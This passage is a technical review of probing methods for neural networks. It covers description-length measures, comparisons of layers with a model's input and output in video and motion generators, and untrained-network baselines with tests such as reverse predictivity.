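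Whitney and colleagues also found real reversals. They compared three representations of MNIST digits: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, and the compressed layer of a variational autoencoder trained on MNIST. The code lengths below are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Representation | Code length, 60 digits | Code length, 31,936 digits | Final loss per digit, 31,936 digits |
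|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on CIFAR-10 | 122.8 | 2,165 | 0.05 |
| Raw pixels | 147.3 | 5,002 | 0.10 |
| Variational autoencoder | 93.8 | 4,898 | 0.13 |

The autoencoder has the shortest code for 60 digits but the highest final loss for 31,936 digits. Its total code length on the larger dataset is still slightly below that of the pixels, because the pixels' lower loss later on has not yet offset their higher loss at the start. The ranking also changed with dataset size for parts of speech in ELMo. The word vectors had the shortest code for 461 words, but the first layer's code was 43 percent shorter than theirs for 474,838 words.

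Their remedy is to fix a target loss ε instead of a number of labels. *Surplus description length* adds up only the loss above the target,

S(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where L(i) is the expected loss after i examples. Once the probe reaches the target and stays there, more data add nothing. If it never reaches the target, the result is only a lower bound. With ε = 0.1 nats on the digits, the CIFAR-10 network had a surplus of 261 nats and the pixels 1,837. The autoencoder had not reached the target, so its surplus was at least 1,705.

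In the example with 1,024 clips, a target of 0.1 bits gives surpluses of 192.0 bits for the trained network and 611.2 for the untrained one. A thousand further clips would add about 100 bits to each total code length but leave both surpluses unchanged, though the surpluses still depend on the choice of target. Whitney and colleagues also propose counting the examples needed to reach the target. The trained network needs 64 clips and the untrained one 256 for a target of 0.7 bits, but both need 512 for a target of 0.1 bits at this spacing of blocks.

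A target below the lowest achievable loss makes the surplus infinite, and researchers rarely know that lowest loss. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the final model's own test loss instead:

excess description length = L_online − n · L_test.

This measure was developed to study whether fine-tuning a language model brings out an ability it already had or teaches it a new one. It is computed from quantities that training already produces, and its expected value is zero for random labels.

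The excess measures how much a probe learned from the labels, so it is low both when there was little left to learn and when the probe could learn nothing. If the test loss in the clip example is 0.1 bits, the excess is again 192.0 bits for the trained network and 611.2 for the untrained one, so the better features have the smaller excess. But a probe on pure noise that always predicts equal probabilities uses 3 bits to encode every label and has a test loss of 3 bits per label, so its excess is zero. The excess therefore needs to be reported with the test loss.

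*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the area above the final loss to estimate a model's description length. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that this interpretation had been only a heuristic, because the online code encodes labels rather than weights. They subtract the final model's loss on its own training labels, and prove that the expected remainder is an upper bound on a description length of the trained weights when the model fits those labels almost perfectly. A strongly regularised linear probe may not fit its labels that closely.

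The measured amount of information in a probe also depends on the code used to estimate it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), the online estimate of the information in a model is typically several times larger than the estimate from a code that trains the model under the guidance of a teacher model. Comparing two networks with the same code is therefore safer than treating either estimate as the amount of information in a probe.

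### Position, speed and other continuous variables

A position in pixels or a speed in metres per second has no fixed list of labels, so the sender and receiver have to agree on a precision Δ and a noise model to encode one. The noise model turns the probe's estimate into a probability density p, and encoding a value y then takes about −log₂(p(y) Δ) bits.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average cost is log₂(σ√(2πe)/Δ). In the earlier example with an R² of 0.96, the ball's position had a standard deviation of 50 pixels and the probe's typical error was 10 pixels.

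| Precision | Guessing the mean (bits) | Probe (bits) | Saving (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 7.69 | 5.37 | 2.32 | 1.43 |
| 0.1 pixel | 11.01 | 8.69 | 2.32 | 1.27 |

Measuring ten times more finely adds 3.32 bits to every label for any probe. The total and the compression ratio are therefore arbitrary, but the difference between two probes at the same precision is meaningful. If the total is computed from the density alone, without the precision Δ, it depends on the unit. For example, if 10 pixels correspond to 0.1 m, the probe's code length becomes −1.27 bits when the researcher switches from pixels to metres.

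Under this noise model, the saving per label is −½ log₂(1 − R²), so a single measurement with plenty of data adds no information beyond R². The online code also measures how quickly the saving grows as labels accumulate.

The noise model can change the result more than the features do. If a probe's typical error is 10 pixels, each label takes about 6.5 bits with σ fixed at 5 pixels and 5.4 bits with σ at 10. Even with σ at 10, one clip on which the probe is wrong by 100 pixels takes 77 bits, a quarter of the trained network's whole code in the example with eight directions. Mixing the normal distribution with a uniform distribution over the 224-pixel frame, given 1 percent of the weight, limits such a label to about 14.5 bits and adds only 0.015 bits to an ordinary one. Estimating σ from the earlier blocks, separately for each network, avoids setting it by hand.

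Dividing the range into bins avoids the need for a noise model and restores a fixed number of labels, K. But with 224 one-pixel bins, each bin has fewer than five of the 1,024 clips on average, and an ordinary classifier has to learn that bin 100 is next to bin 101. Wider bins are easier to learn but hide small errors. With eight bins of 28 pixels, a probe that is always 3 pixels off will have almost the same code length as one that is exact.

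### Blocks, optimisers and video data

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a description-length probe of a video or human-motion model. Researchers still use the method mainly on text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, applies it to importance scores taken from explanations that highlight parts of a text.

The closest precedents concern time series and small transformers. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) uses an online code with control tasks on Chronos, a time-series model. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023) measures the code length of linear probes at each layer of transformers trained on multi-step tasks. The location of a target, one of the probed variables, had a long code in every layer.

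The usual block sizes don't work for a small motion dataset. Voita and Titov fitted their probes to growing portions of about 950,000 words, starting at 0.1 percent and roughly doubling up to half. Joseph and colleagues' rolling-ball dataset has 392 clips, so 0.1 percent of it is less than one clip. Blocks that start at 8 or 16 clips and double in size, like Blier and Ollivier's, would suit it better.

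The choice of block sizes alone can change the totals considerably. If the researcher in the example used blocks of 64, 192 and 768 clips, the same probes would give 422.4 bits for the trained network and 1,113.6 for the untrained one. The gap would grow from 419.2 to 691.2 bits even though neither network had changed. The researcher would also never fit a probe to 512 clips, and so would not see the two networks tie at that size.

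The fitting procedure matters most in the early blocks. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* trains every probe for 70 passes through its share of the data. With 100,000 examples in batches of 100, the probe trained on 0.1 percent of them would get 70 updates and the probe trained on half would get 35,000. A high description length for the early blocks could then mean that the probe had too few updates rather than too few labels. Training each probe until its validation loss stops improving distinguishes these two explanations. The order of the clips also changes the total description length, so with a few hundred clips it is worth averaging over several shuffles.

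In video, all frames of a clip belong in the same block, because leakage between neighbouring frames would shorten the code for both trained and untrained networks.

Publishing the code length per label at every training size, not just the total, solves several of these problems. Readers can then see where two networks' curves cross, compute the surplus for their own target, and check whether an untrained network was still improving when the data ran out.

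The whole curve depends on the probe and its settings. Voita and Titov found stable results across ten probes of different widths and depths, but they did not vary feature scale or penalty strength. In the variational code, a normal prior can disadvantage untrained networks in the same way as a fixed ridge penalty. If features are ten times smaller, a weight of 0.5 has to become 5, which adds at least 18 bits under a standard normal prior. With the online code, the researcher can rescale the features and choose the penalty for each network using only the blocks already sent.

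## Comparing a layer with the model's own input and output

The controls described so far change the network's weights, the labels or the number of labelled examples. A researcher can also keep these fixed and fit a second probe to the trained network's input or output. In 2026, several researchers did this with generators of video and human movement, and their conclusions appear to conflict. Two teams found physical quantities in the layers of video generators that their probes could not find in the input. They concluded that the networks compute these quantities. Ghorbani looked for physical information that was in the layers of motion generators but not in their output, and found almost none.

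### What processing can and cannot add

Let X be a network's input, A the activations of one layer and Y the variable of interest. The network computes A from X, so the data-processing inequality gives

I(A; Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is the mutual information. If the network computes its output from A alone, the output likewise cannot contain more about Y than A does. A probe that scores higher on a layer than on the input has therefore found the same information in a form that suits the probe better.

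Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this difference in form measurable. They first fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average cost, in −log probability, at which any member of V can predict Y from X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest cost without X. Usable information is the difference:

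I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a suitable fixed variance, usable information equals R² times the variance of Y. A linear probe's R² therefore already measures usable information.

Processing can increase usable information, but not mutual information. In Xu and colleagues' example, decrypting a message leaves its mutual information with the topic unchanged, but increases the usable information, which was almost zero for any realistic reader. In the earlier example of an object behind a screen, a linear classifier gets 0 bits about whether the event is possible from the object's presence before and after. If a network adds the product of those two values, the classifier gets the full 1 bit.

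Comparing two scores does not show whether a layer adds anything to a baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure this directly:

gain = score(baseline + layer) − score(baseline).

For the second score, they replace the layer's values with zeros, which keeps the probe's inputs the same size. Suppose Y = a + b, where a and b are independent and have equal variance. If the baseline contains only a and the layer only b, each has an R² of 0.5, so subtracting one from the other gives 0. The conditional gain is 0.5, because adding the layer to the baseline raises R² from 0.5 to 1. If the baseline and the layer both contain only a, the conditional gain is 0.

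The gain in R² has to be read together with the baseline's score. Ghorbani proves that, for predictors with normal errors of adjustable size, the conditional usable information is

½ ln[(1 − R² of baseline) / (1 − R² of both)]

nats. A rise in R² from 0.30 to 0.38 is worth 0.06 nats, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.98 is worth 0.80.

### Balance, flight and falling in generated motion

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many steps. At each step, the models that Ghorbani studied estimate the finished motion. This clean-motion estimate is a complete animation, so a researcher can measure its joints as in the final motion.

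The three models, a 50-step MDM, a 1,000-step MDM and MotionDiffuse, turn a sentence into six seconds of movement. Each has 8 transformer layers with 512 activations per frame and represents a frame of movement with 263 numbers. For each model, Ghorbani generated four motions per prompt from 250 prompts with each of three random seeds, for a total of 9,000 motions. Few of them contained jumps, so Ghorbani added 2,940 motions per model from 245 jump-heavy prompts.

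All labels come from the joints of the final motion. The balance label is the distance from a shifted centre of mass to the edge of the area under the feet, and is negative when the shifted point is outside that area. Ghorbani shifted the centre of mass in its direction of travel by v√(h/g), where v is its horizontal velocity, h its height and g gravity. At 1.2 m/s and a height of 0.95 m, the shift is 37 cm. A frame is in flight when neither foot touches the ground. The fall rate comes from a parabola fitted to the height of the centre of mass while the body is in the air, and should be 9.81 m/s². Ghorbani classed anything below 2 m/s² as floating and analysed it separately.

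A fifth of the way through denoising, linear probes on the best layer of the 50-step MDM predicted the final motion's balance with an R² of 0.84. For flight, they had an AUC of 0.97, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random flight frame above a random ground frame. Balance computed directly from the model's output at that step, an estimate of the final motion, had an R² of 0.78, and a linear probe on that estimate reached 0.72. By the usual standard of probing studies, the layers predicted the final motion better than the model's output did.

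A linear probe on the last layer has a built-in advantage over one on the model's output. In MDM, a fixed linear map turns the last layer's 512 activations into the 263 numbers of the estimate. The sampler then adds a correction from a second pass without the prompt. Any weighted sum of the uncorrected estimate is therefore also a weighted sum of the activations. With enough data, a linear probe on the last layer cannot do worse than one on the uncorrected estimate, whatever the network has learned.

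Ghorbani removed this advantage by using the same types of readout for the layer and the estimate. These were ridge regression and neural networks in five configurations, chosen and tuned on held-out prompts. The estimate's readout also received the physical labels computed from the estimate. When the layer and the estimate were read together, the procedure could use the estimate alone, so that the difficulty of fitting both would not hide a gain from adding the layer. The table gives R² for balance and fall rate and AUC for flight, all at 20 percent of denoising. The fall-rate scores are for the jump-heavy prompts.

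| | Computed from estimate | Layer, linear | Estimate, tuned | Layer, tuned | Both, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, MDM 50-step | 0.784 | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| Balance, MDM 1,000-step | 0.655 | 0.720 | 0.779 | 0.765 | 0.777 |
| Balance, MotionDiffuse | 0.124 | 0.620 | 0.823 | 0.700 | 0.823 |
| Flight, MDM 50-step | 0.876 | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Flight, MotionDiffuse | 0.778 | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.905 | 0.939 |
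| Fall rate, MDM 50-step | 0.152 | 0.374 | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| Fall rate, MDM 1,000-step | 0.161 | 0.273 | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.363 |
| Fall rate, MotionDiffuse | 0.289 | 0.326 | 0.365 | 0.326 | 0.390 |

For balance and flight, adding a layer to the estimate gained at most 0.01. For MotionDiffuse, the result depends heavily on the choice of readout. A linear probe on its layer beats the directly computed balance by 0.50, but the tuned estimate beats the tuned layer by 0.12.

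Anyone can compute the computed labels from the estimate, so it is fair to count them as part of what the model's output makes available. Without these labels, the 50-step MDM's estimate loses its lead for balance and scores 0.869, level with the tuned layer.

The fall rate is the clear exception. Adding a layer to the estimate raised R² by about 0.08 on both versions of MDM (0.077 on the 50-step version, with a 95 percent interval from 0.051 to 0.107). Information about when a jump would happen does not fully explain the gain, which was still 0.069 in the 92 percent of falling frames where the estimate already placed the body in the air. The prompt text did not explain it either. On MotionDiffuse the gain was only 0.025, and it vanished in one of two repeat fits.

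The gain on MDM also faded, to 0.043 at 40 percent of denoising and below 0.02 at 60 percent. It has to reach zero by the end, when the final motion follows from the estimate. So for part of the process, MDM's layers carry information about the fall rate that none of the readouts could extract from the model's estimate.

### Could the method have found a gain?

A gain of zero means little if the method would have missed a real one, so Ghorbani ran a positive control on the 50-step MDM. The procedure took the part of each label that the estimate's readout had failed to predict, mixed in enough noise that the result would raise R² by 0.005, and added it to the layer's activations along a random direction. For the balance label, the tuned readouts found a gain of 0.013, compared with 0.000 for the unmodified layer.

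For flight, the overall AUC was so close to its ceiling that it barely rose even when the control added a signal worth 0.02. The correlation between predictions and labels among motions that share a prompt, compared at the same frame, did detect the smallest signal, so the result for flight depends on that score. Because the control adds a signal that a linear readout can use, it does not show that the method would find information that a linear readout can't easily use. Ghorbani accepts that a stronger readout could raise the layer's score.

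The amount of training data can reverse the comparison. In a pilot study with 52 training prompts, balance computed from the estimate scored higher than the best layer, 0.832 to 0.814. The computed balance needs almost no fitting and scores about 0.78 with any number of prompts. A linear probe on the layer has 512 weights to fit, and its R² rises from 0.55 with 13 prompts to 0.74 with 52, 0.80 with 100 and 0.84 with about 200. The probe therefore overtakes the computed balance somewhere between 52 and 100 prompts. The curves used to calculate description length can cross in the same way.

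Even 200 prompts may be too few to tell which tuned readout is better. For balance on the 50-step MDM, the estimate's lead over the layer shrank from 0.060 at 100 prompts to 0.026 at 200, while the conditional gain stayed within 0.003 of zero at every prompt count. But for the fall rate on the 1,000-step MDM, the conditional gain was about 0.02 at 50 and 100 prompts and 0.076 at 192, so its final size is still uncertain.

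### Physical quantities in noisy video

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, compared layers with the input instead. They simulated 200 videos each of rolling balls, colliding balls and projectiles, compressed them, added noise and passed them once through each of three video generators: Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. The models also received the clean first frame. For the layers, they fitted ridge probes to the average of the tokens in a disk around the ball, about 1 to 2 percent of all tokens. For the baseline, they fitted the same kind of probe to the same disk of the noisy compressed video, combined with the first frame.

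With equal amounts of signal and noise, the probes predicted gravity from the activations with an average R² of 0.92 for Wan, 0.90 for CogVideoX and 0.61 for Open-Sora. The baseline reached 0.2 to 0.3. Even at the lowest noise level, probes on the activations still beat the baseline by 0.40 to 0.69 for gravity and launch angle. For rolling speed and direction, however, the baseline caught up as the noise fell. At the strongest noise, the baseline was at chance, but probes on the activations could already predict the ball's motion, especially in Wan and CogVideoX.

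The activations are a function of the noisy input and the first frame, so by the data-processing inequality the input at that noise level cannot be uninformative, although Kneifl and colleagues describe it that way. The noise has 10,000 times the power of the video, so a typical video value is a hundredth the size of the noise. But Wan's compressed clip has about 2.1 million values. If two possible paths of the ball differ in 1 to 2 percent of those values, by about a hundredth of the noise in each, the differences add up to 1.4 to 2 standard deviations. This rough estimate assumes an observer who knows what to look for, and the clean first frame helps with that. A trained denoiser can learn to combine these small differences, but a linear probe on an average over the disk cannot.

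The gravity baseline is weak for a different reason. A projectile's height is z₀ + vt − ½gt², so gravity is a weighted sum of its heights at any three moments. A linear probe given the true heights would have an R² of 1. The height at the end of the clip alone would give about 0.5, for the ranges of starting height, launch speed and gravity that the simulator used. But the disk moves with the ball, and the baseline averages over the disk and over time, which removes most of the information about height. The low score therefore doesn't show that the input contains little information about gravity, only that this average does.

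Wan's tokens must contain more than their own locations. If each token carried only its location, the averages of the activations might preserve some information about the ball's height, but the ball's average height over the clip would predict gravity with an R² of only about 0.3, too low to explain Wan's score. Probes on the activations of a single compressed frame predicted gravity with an R² of 0.41 to 0.81, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 for the same frame of the clean compressed video. The transformer evidently moves information from the rest of the clip to positions near the ball.

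The team also tested whether the models use the information that the probes decode. They chose 52 random seeds from which the ball rolled left, and pushed the activations towards the probe's "right" direction during the first quarter of denoising. The ball then rolled right in 45 percent of cases for Wan, 35 percent for CogVideoX and 31 percent for Open-Sora. Requesting a roll to the right in the prompt produced one in 30, 2 and 4 percent of cases, respectively, and pushing the activations the opposite way never did. Steering worked only for direction, so the experiment does not show whether the models use gravity.

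### A latent that seemed to lack plausibility

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) made the strongest claim about construction. They concluded that the diffusion model itself constructs the signal that distinguishes possible from impossible events. They probed small versions of Wan, CogVideoX and LTX for this distinction in real benchmark videos. They ran each generator backwards, from a clean compressed video (the latent) to noise, and averaged each block's tokens to get activations. On the IntPhys and InfLevel benchmarks, linear probes on Wan judged 81.27 percent of single videos correctly, compared with 71.36 percent for the large version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the clean latent scored 50 percent.

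Ghorbani repeated the latent test on the 360 videos of the IntPhys development set, keeping the four versions of each scene on the same side of every split. The score is the share of same-scene pairs in which the probe ranks the possible video above the impossible one, so chance is 50 percent.

| Linear readout of the clean latent | Correct pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Average over space and time | 52.1 |
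| Each frame separately | 50.4 |
| Each frame on a 4 by 4 grid | 54.4 |
| The same, plus signed changes between frames | 52.2 |
| Absolute changes between frames on the grid | 77.9 |
| Each frame on the grid, plus absolute changes | 79.6 |

The transformation that mattered involves no training. It averages the latent within each grid cell, subtracts each frame from the next and takes the absolute value. To see why the absolute value helps, suppose that a cell has the value 1 when it contains an object and 0 when it doesn't. In the possible videos the object stays (1, 1) or is never there (0, 0), and in the impossible ones it vanishes (1, 0) or appears (0, 1). The signed change is 0 for both possible videos, and −1 and +1 for the impossible ones. Both pairs average 0, so no weight on the signed change can separate them. The absolute change is 0 for both possible videos and 1 for both impossible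 ones, so a weight on it can.

Averaging the latent over frames also discards their order, so chance accuracy on the average could not show that plausibility was missing from the latent itself.

Unlike in this example, a screen in real IntPhys videos often hides the moment when an object vanishes. Ghorbani ruled out a general flicker in the impossible videos, because the largest change in a video was no better than chance at identifying them. The simulator could still have left a local trace of how it produced the impossible versions. If the latent contains such a trace, the probes on the transformer may be reading it too.

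The transformer's computation still matters. On single videos, the transformed latent gave only 62 percent accuracy, well below the 81.27 percent from Wan's activations, although the 81.27 percent average also includes InfLevel. Esmati and colleagues also ran Wan backwards in 20 steps instead of 100. The recovered noise still reproduced the video with only mild quality loss, but probe accuracy fell from 82 to 57 percent. The 20-step run started from the same latent, so it lost the form in which a linear probe could use the information.

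### Five checks, and what the video studies can claim

Ghorbani recommends five checks before anyone claims that a generator knows more than it shows:

1. Read the model's own clean estimate with the same family of readouts as the layer, tuned in the same way. Report what each layer adds to it, and use a positive control to show that the score could detect a gain.
2. Score predictions within groups that share a prompt or scene, and repeat the comparison with different amounts of training data.
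3. Try simple fixed transformations of the input before concluding that it lacks a variable.
4. Find out what makes the label vary. In the main motion data, the fitted gravity mostly distinguished floating bodies from falling ones, which the estimate already showed.
5. If the aim is to stop bad samples early, compare the probe with a check of the model's preview and with a perfect detector. Stopping MDM whenever its estimate floated saved 3 to 10 percent of the computation, and a perfect detector would have saved 7 to 23 percent.

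The input baseline of Kneifl and colleagues satisfies part of the first check, since they used ridge regression with the same pooling for both the input and the layers. But neither video study tried a nonlinear transformation of the input or compared the layers with a tuned readout of the model's own estimate. Their experiments can support the claim that the transformer builds a more usable form of physical information, but they cannot show that the generator has knowledge that is missing from its output.

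The strongest argument for construction is that later layers also have limited computing power, so they need information in a form they can use. Wan turns a signal buried in noise into one that a weighted sum can recover, and pushing the activations along the direction of those weights changes the video. Ghorbani's argument is strongest where somebody wants to act on hidden knowledge. For balance and flight, looking inside the motion models reveals nothing more than a careful examination of their estimates. Both arguments can be right, because a network can process its input heavily and put the result directly into its output. Nobody has yet run Ghorbani's comparison on a video generator.

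### What an untrained copy would add

None of the three studies reports a run with untrained weights. The closest substitute is Jain and Wu's random copy of Wan 2.2, from which probes could read position and contact above chance.

An untrained copy of the transformer would separate the effect of training from the effect of the architecture, which the input baseline combines. Suppose a probe for gravity had an R² of 0.3 on the input, 0.6 on an untrained copy and 0.9 on the trained transformer. The trained transformer would improve on the input by 0.6, but half of that gain would come from its architecture. The input baseline alone therefore cannot show that training made a variable readable.

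An untrained copy cannot reveal whether a trained model's layers contain information about the finished motion that the model's own estimate lacks. The untrained copy's estimate bears no useful relation to a finished motion, so comparing its layers with that estimate doesn't provide a meaningful baseline. A trained layer could score far above an untrained one and still add no information to the trained model's estimate.

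The high-noise results of Kneifl and colleagues are the least likely to come from the architecture. Random layers roughly preserve the distances between inputs, and at the strongest noise level those distances come almost entirely from the noise. An untrained copy of the model should then do little better than the input baseline at that level.

With clean input, the outcome is harder to predict and may differ between models. Each token in Wan 2.1 covers one compressed frame, so an untrained copy could compare frames only through its nearly uniform attention. In CogVideoX-1.5, each token covers two compressed frames, so random weights and a nonlinear step can respond to the change between them. For the plausibility probes, a researcher would also have to feed the untrained copy the intermediate states from the trained model's backward run, because random weights would not define a meaningful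 path from a video to noise.

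## What follows when an untrained network scores as well as a trained one

Kutluozen and colleagues ran drawn scenes of people and animals through ResNet-50 and fitted probes for the figures' positions. The probes reached a mean R² of 0.93 on the trained network and 0.95 on a copy with random weights. Results like this don't establish that the two networks have the same representations, or that training taught the network nothing about the variable. The scores may only look equal, and very different representations can produce the same score. A trained network may also rely on a variable that random weights already made available.

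### Comparing four scores instead of two

Running a control task on both networks gives four scores. In this invented example, the probe names the direction of a rolling ball.

| | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Untrained network | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Difference | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The probe scores 0.15 higher on the trained network than on the untrained one. Training also raised the control score by 0.05, so the probe recognises individual types of clip slightly better in the trained network. Subtracting this 0.05 from the 0.15 gives the difference in selectivity, 0.10. This is a cautious estimate of how much more readable direction has become, because the probe may not rely on recognising types in the real task at all. In that case, the whole 0.15 reflects the change in readability.

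The subtraction also assumes that a point of accuracy means the same at any level, which is doubtful. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 removes three quarters of the errors, while going from 0.35 to 0.40 removes one in thirteen. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the gap is 1.56 on the real labels and 0.21 on the control, so 86 percent of it remains after the subtraction, compared with 67 percent in plain accuracy.

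Other combinations of the four scores call for different conclusions.

| Real labels, trained / untrained | Control labels, trained / untrained | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.60 | Training made types easier to tell apart, which could explain the whole gap |
| 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.40 / 0.70 | The features differ: training made types harder to recognise at no cost to the variable |
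| 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.40 / 0.40 | Neither comparison detects an effect of training |
| 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.40 / 0.40 | Training made the variable harder to read |

Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's second layer and a random recurrent network had nearly equal scores on the real task but different scores on the control task.

The trained and untrained networks may also both score 0.95 because no probe could do better. If 5 percent of the test labels are wrong, a perfect probe scores 0.95, and features that differ greatly in quality can all reach that limit. Using fewer training labels, or predicting direction to the nearest 10 degrees instead of 45, moves both scores below the limit. Description length would also show a difference in how much training data or how complex a probe is needed to reach it.

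Variation between random seeds matters just as much. Suppose the untrained score of 0.80 is the mean of five networks that scored 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.86. Their standard deviation is 0.045, and if the scores follow a normal distribution, a sixth untrained network would score between 0.66 and 0.94 with 95 percent probability. The trained score of 0.95 lies just outside this range, so the gap between the trained and untrained scores is probably real. If the control scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.03, the corresponding range for an untrained network's selectivity is 0.29 to 0.61. The trained network's selectivity of 0.55 lies well inside this range, so the difference in selectivity could be due to the choice of seeds.

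A gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish equality either. Claiming equality requires choosing a margin in advance, say 0.02, and showing that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within it. The mean of the five untrained networks above is uncertain by 0.056 in each direction, so they couldn't support that claim even if the observed gap were zero. With the same spread, it would take about 22 seeds to reduce that uncertainty to 0.02.

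### Three tests of how features hold a variable

Even if the trained and untrained networks' scores really are equal, Kutluozen and colleagues argue that a probe's R² does not measure how much of the representation concerns the variable. They propose three further tests.

The test they call reverse predictivity swaps the two sides of the regression. It predicts all the features from the variables and measures the share of the features' total variance that the variables explain:

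R²_rev = 1 − (unexplained variance of the features) / (total variance of the features).

If two of 100 equal-variance features are copies of the two variables of interest and the other 98 are unrelated to them, a linear probe recovers both variables perfectly, but R²_rev is 0.02. With r variables, R²_rev can't exceed the share of variance in the features' r largest principal components. Dividing R²_rev by this maximum makes it easier to compare networks whose variance is spread over different numbers of components.

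Spectral concentration measures how well the variables predict the r largest components, weighting each equally. The researcher rescales these components to equal variance, predicts each from the variables and averages the shares of variance explained.

In the transfer test, the researcher fits a probe under one condition and applies it under another, such as a new drawing style. A probe that relies on details specific to the first style will do badly on the new one.

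Kutluozen and colleagues checked these tests in a simulation where they knew the right answer. They drew two variables evenly between −1 and 1, turned them into 256 cosines with random frequencies, and fed these to a small ReLU network. They left one version of the network untrained and trained two others until a weighted sum of the features recovered the variables. For one of the trained versions, they used weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights.

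The following results are for a width of 1,024, well above the roughly 100 random features that were enough for the ordinary probe. In the transfer test, the probe learned from points near the centre of the square and predicted those further out.

| Network | Probe R² | R²_rev | Transfer R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trained, without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
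| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.89 |

All three networks have a perfect probe score, but the share of feature variance explained by the two variables ranges from a fifth to nearly all, and it differs even between the two trained networks. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that training moves the variables into directions with more variance because weight decay penalizes the large weights needed to read them from low-variance directions.

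The other measures separate the untrained network less sharply at this width. Its spectral concentration is 0.71, against 1.00 for the network with weight decay. Its two largest components hold 25 percent of the variance, so its R²_rev can be at most 0.25, and the measured value of about 0.2 is roughly 80 percent of that maximum. The largest components therefore follow the variables fairly well. The main difference is that the untrained network spreads the rest of its variance over hundreds of smaller components.

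Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a variable encoded faithfully along a curve also scores low on these tests, so low scores do not prove that the features hold much besides the variable. For example, suppose z is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the features are z, cos(πz), cos(2πz) and cos(3πz). All four depend on z alone, and a probe recovers z perfectly. But the cosines take equal values at z and −z, so a linear function of z predicts none of their variance. R²_rev is 0.18 and spectral concentration is 0. Predicting the features from a flexible function of z instead of a linear one would raise R²_rev to 1 here, but would change nothing for the 98 unrelated features in the earlier example.

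### Image encoders and their untrained copies

Kutluozen and colleagues applied the tests to seven pretrained encoders. Each of their pictures shows four people and two animals, and each layout is drawn in both an underwater style and a Western style. The variables are the figures' 12 position coordinates. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned without labels, DeiT and ResNet-50 learned to classify images, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. Each cell gives the trained encoder's score, followed by that of one untrained copy. Transfer is the correlation between predicted and true positions when a probe fitted on one style is tested on the other.

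| Encoder | Probe R² | R²_rev | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT, base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
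| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

The three sizes of DINOv3 show how an ordinary probe could miss the effect of training. Their outputs have 384, 768 and 1,024 features. As expected from the random-features theorem, the untrained score rises with size, from 0.45 to 0.74, and the gap between trained and untrained scores shrinks from 0.41 to 0.17. The larger networks also differ in other ways, such as having more units per layer, so output width may not be the only cause. Over the same range, the untrained R²_rev stays at about 0.02, far below the trained values.

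ResNet-50 is the only encoder in the table whose trained and untrained versions have about equal probe scores. The positions explain a third of the variance in the trained features and a fifth in the untrained features, but the untrained copy does better on transfer, by 0.46 to 0.27. Which version represents position better therefore depends on the test. Kutluozen and colleagues kept ResNet-50 out of their overall counts because its untrained copy used batch normalisation with uncalibrated statistics.

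The pixel control makes the transformer results harder to interpret. A linear probe on the pictures, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, had an R² of 0.995, higher than for any encoder. The positions explained 17 percent of the variance in the pixels, about the same as in the features of trained DINOv3. This was 42 percent of the ceiling, compared with 31 percent for the base version of DINOv3. A large difference in R²_rev between a trained transformer and its untrained copy may therefore mean that random layers diluted the position signal in the pixels, while trained layers preserved or rebuilt it. Transfer is better evidence of learning for most of these transformers, but CLIP's untrained copy does almost as well as the trained one on that test too.

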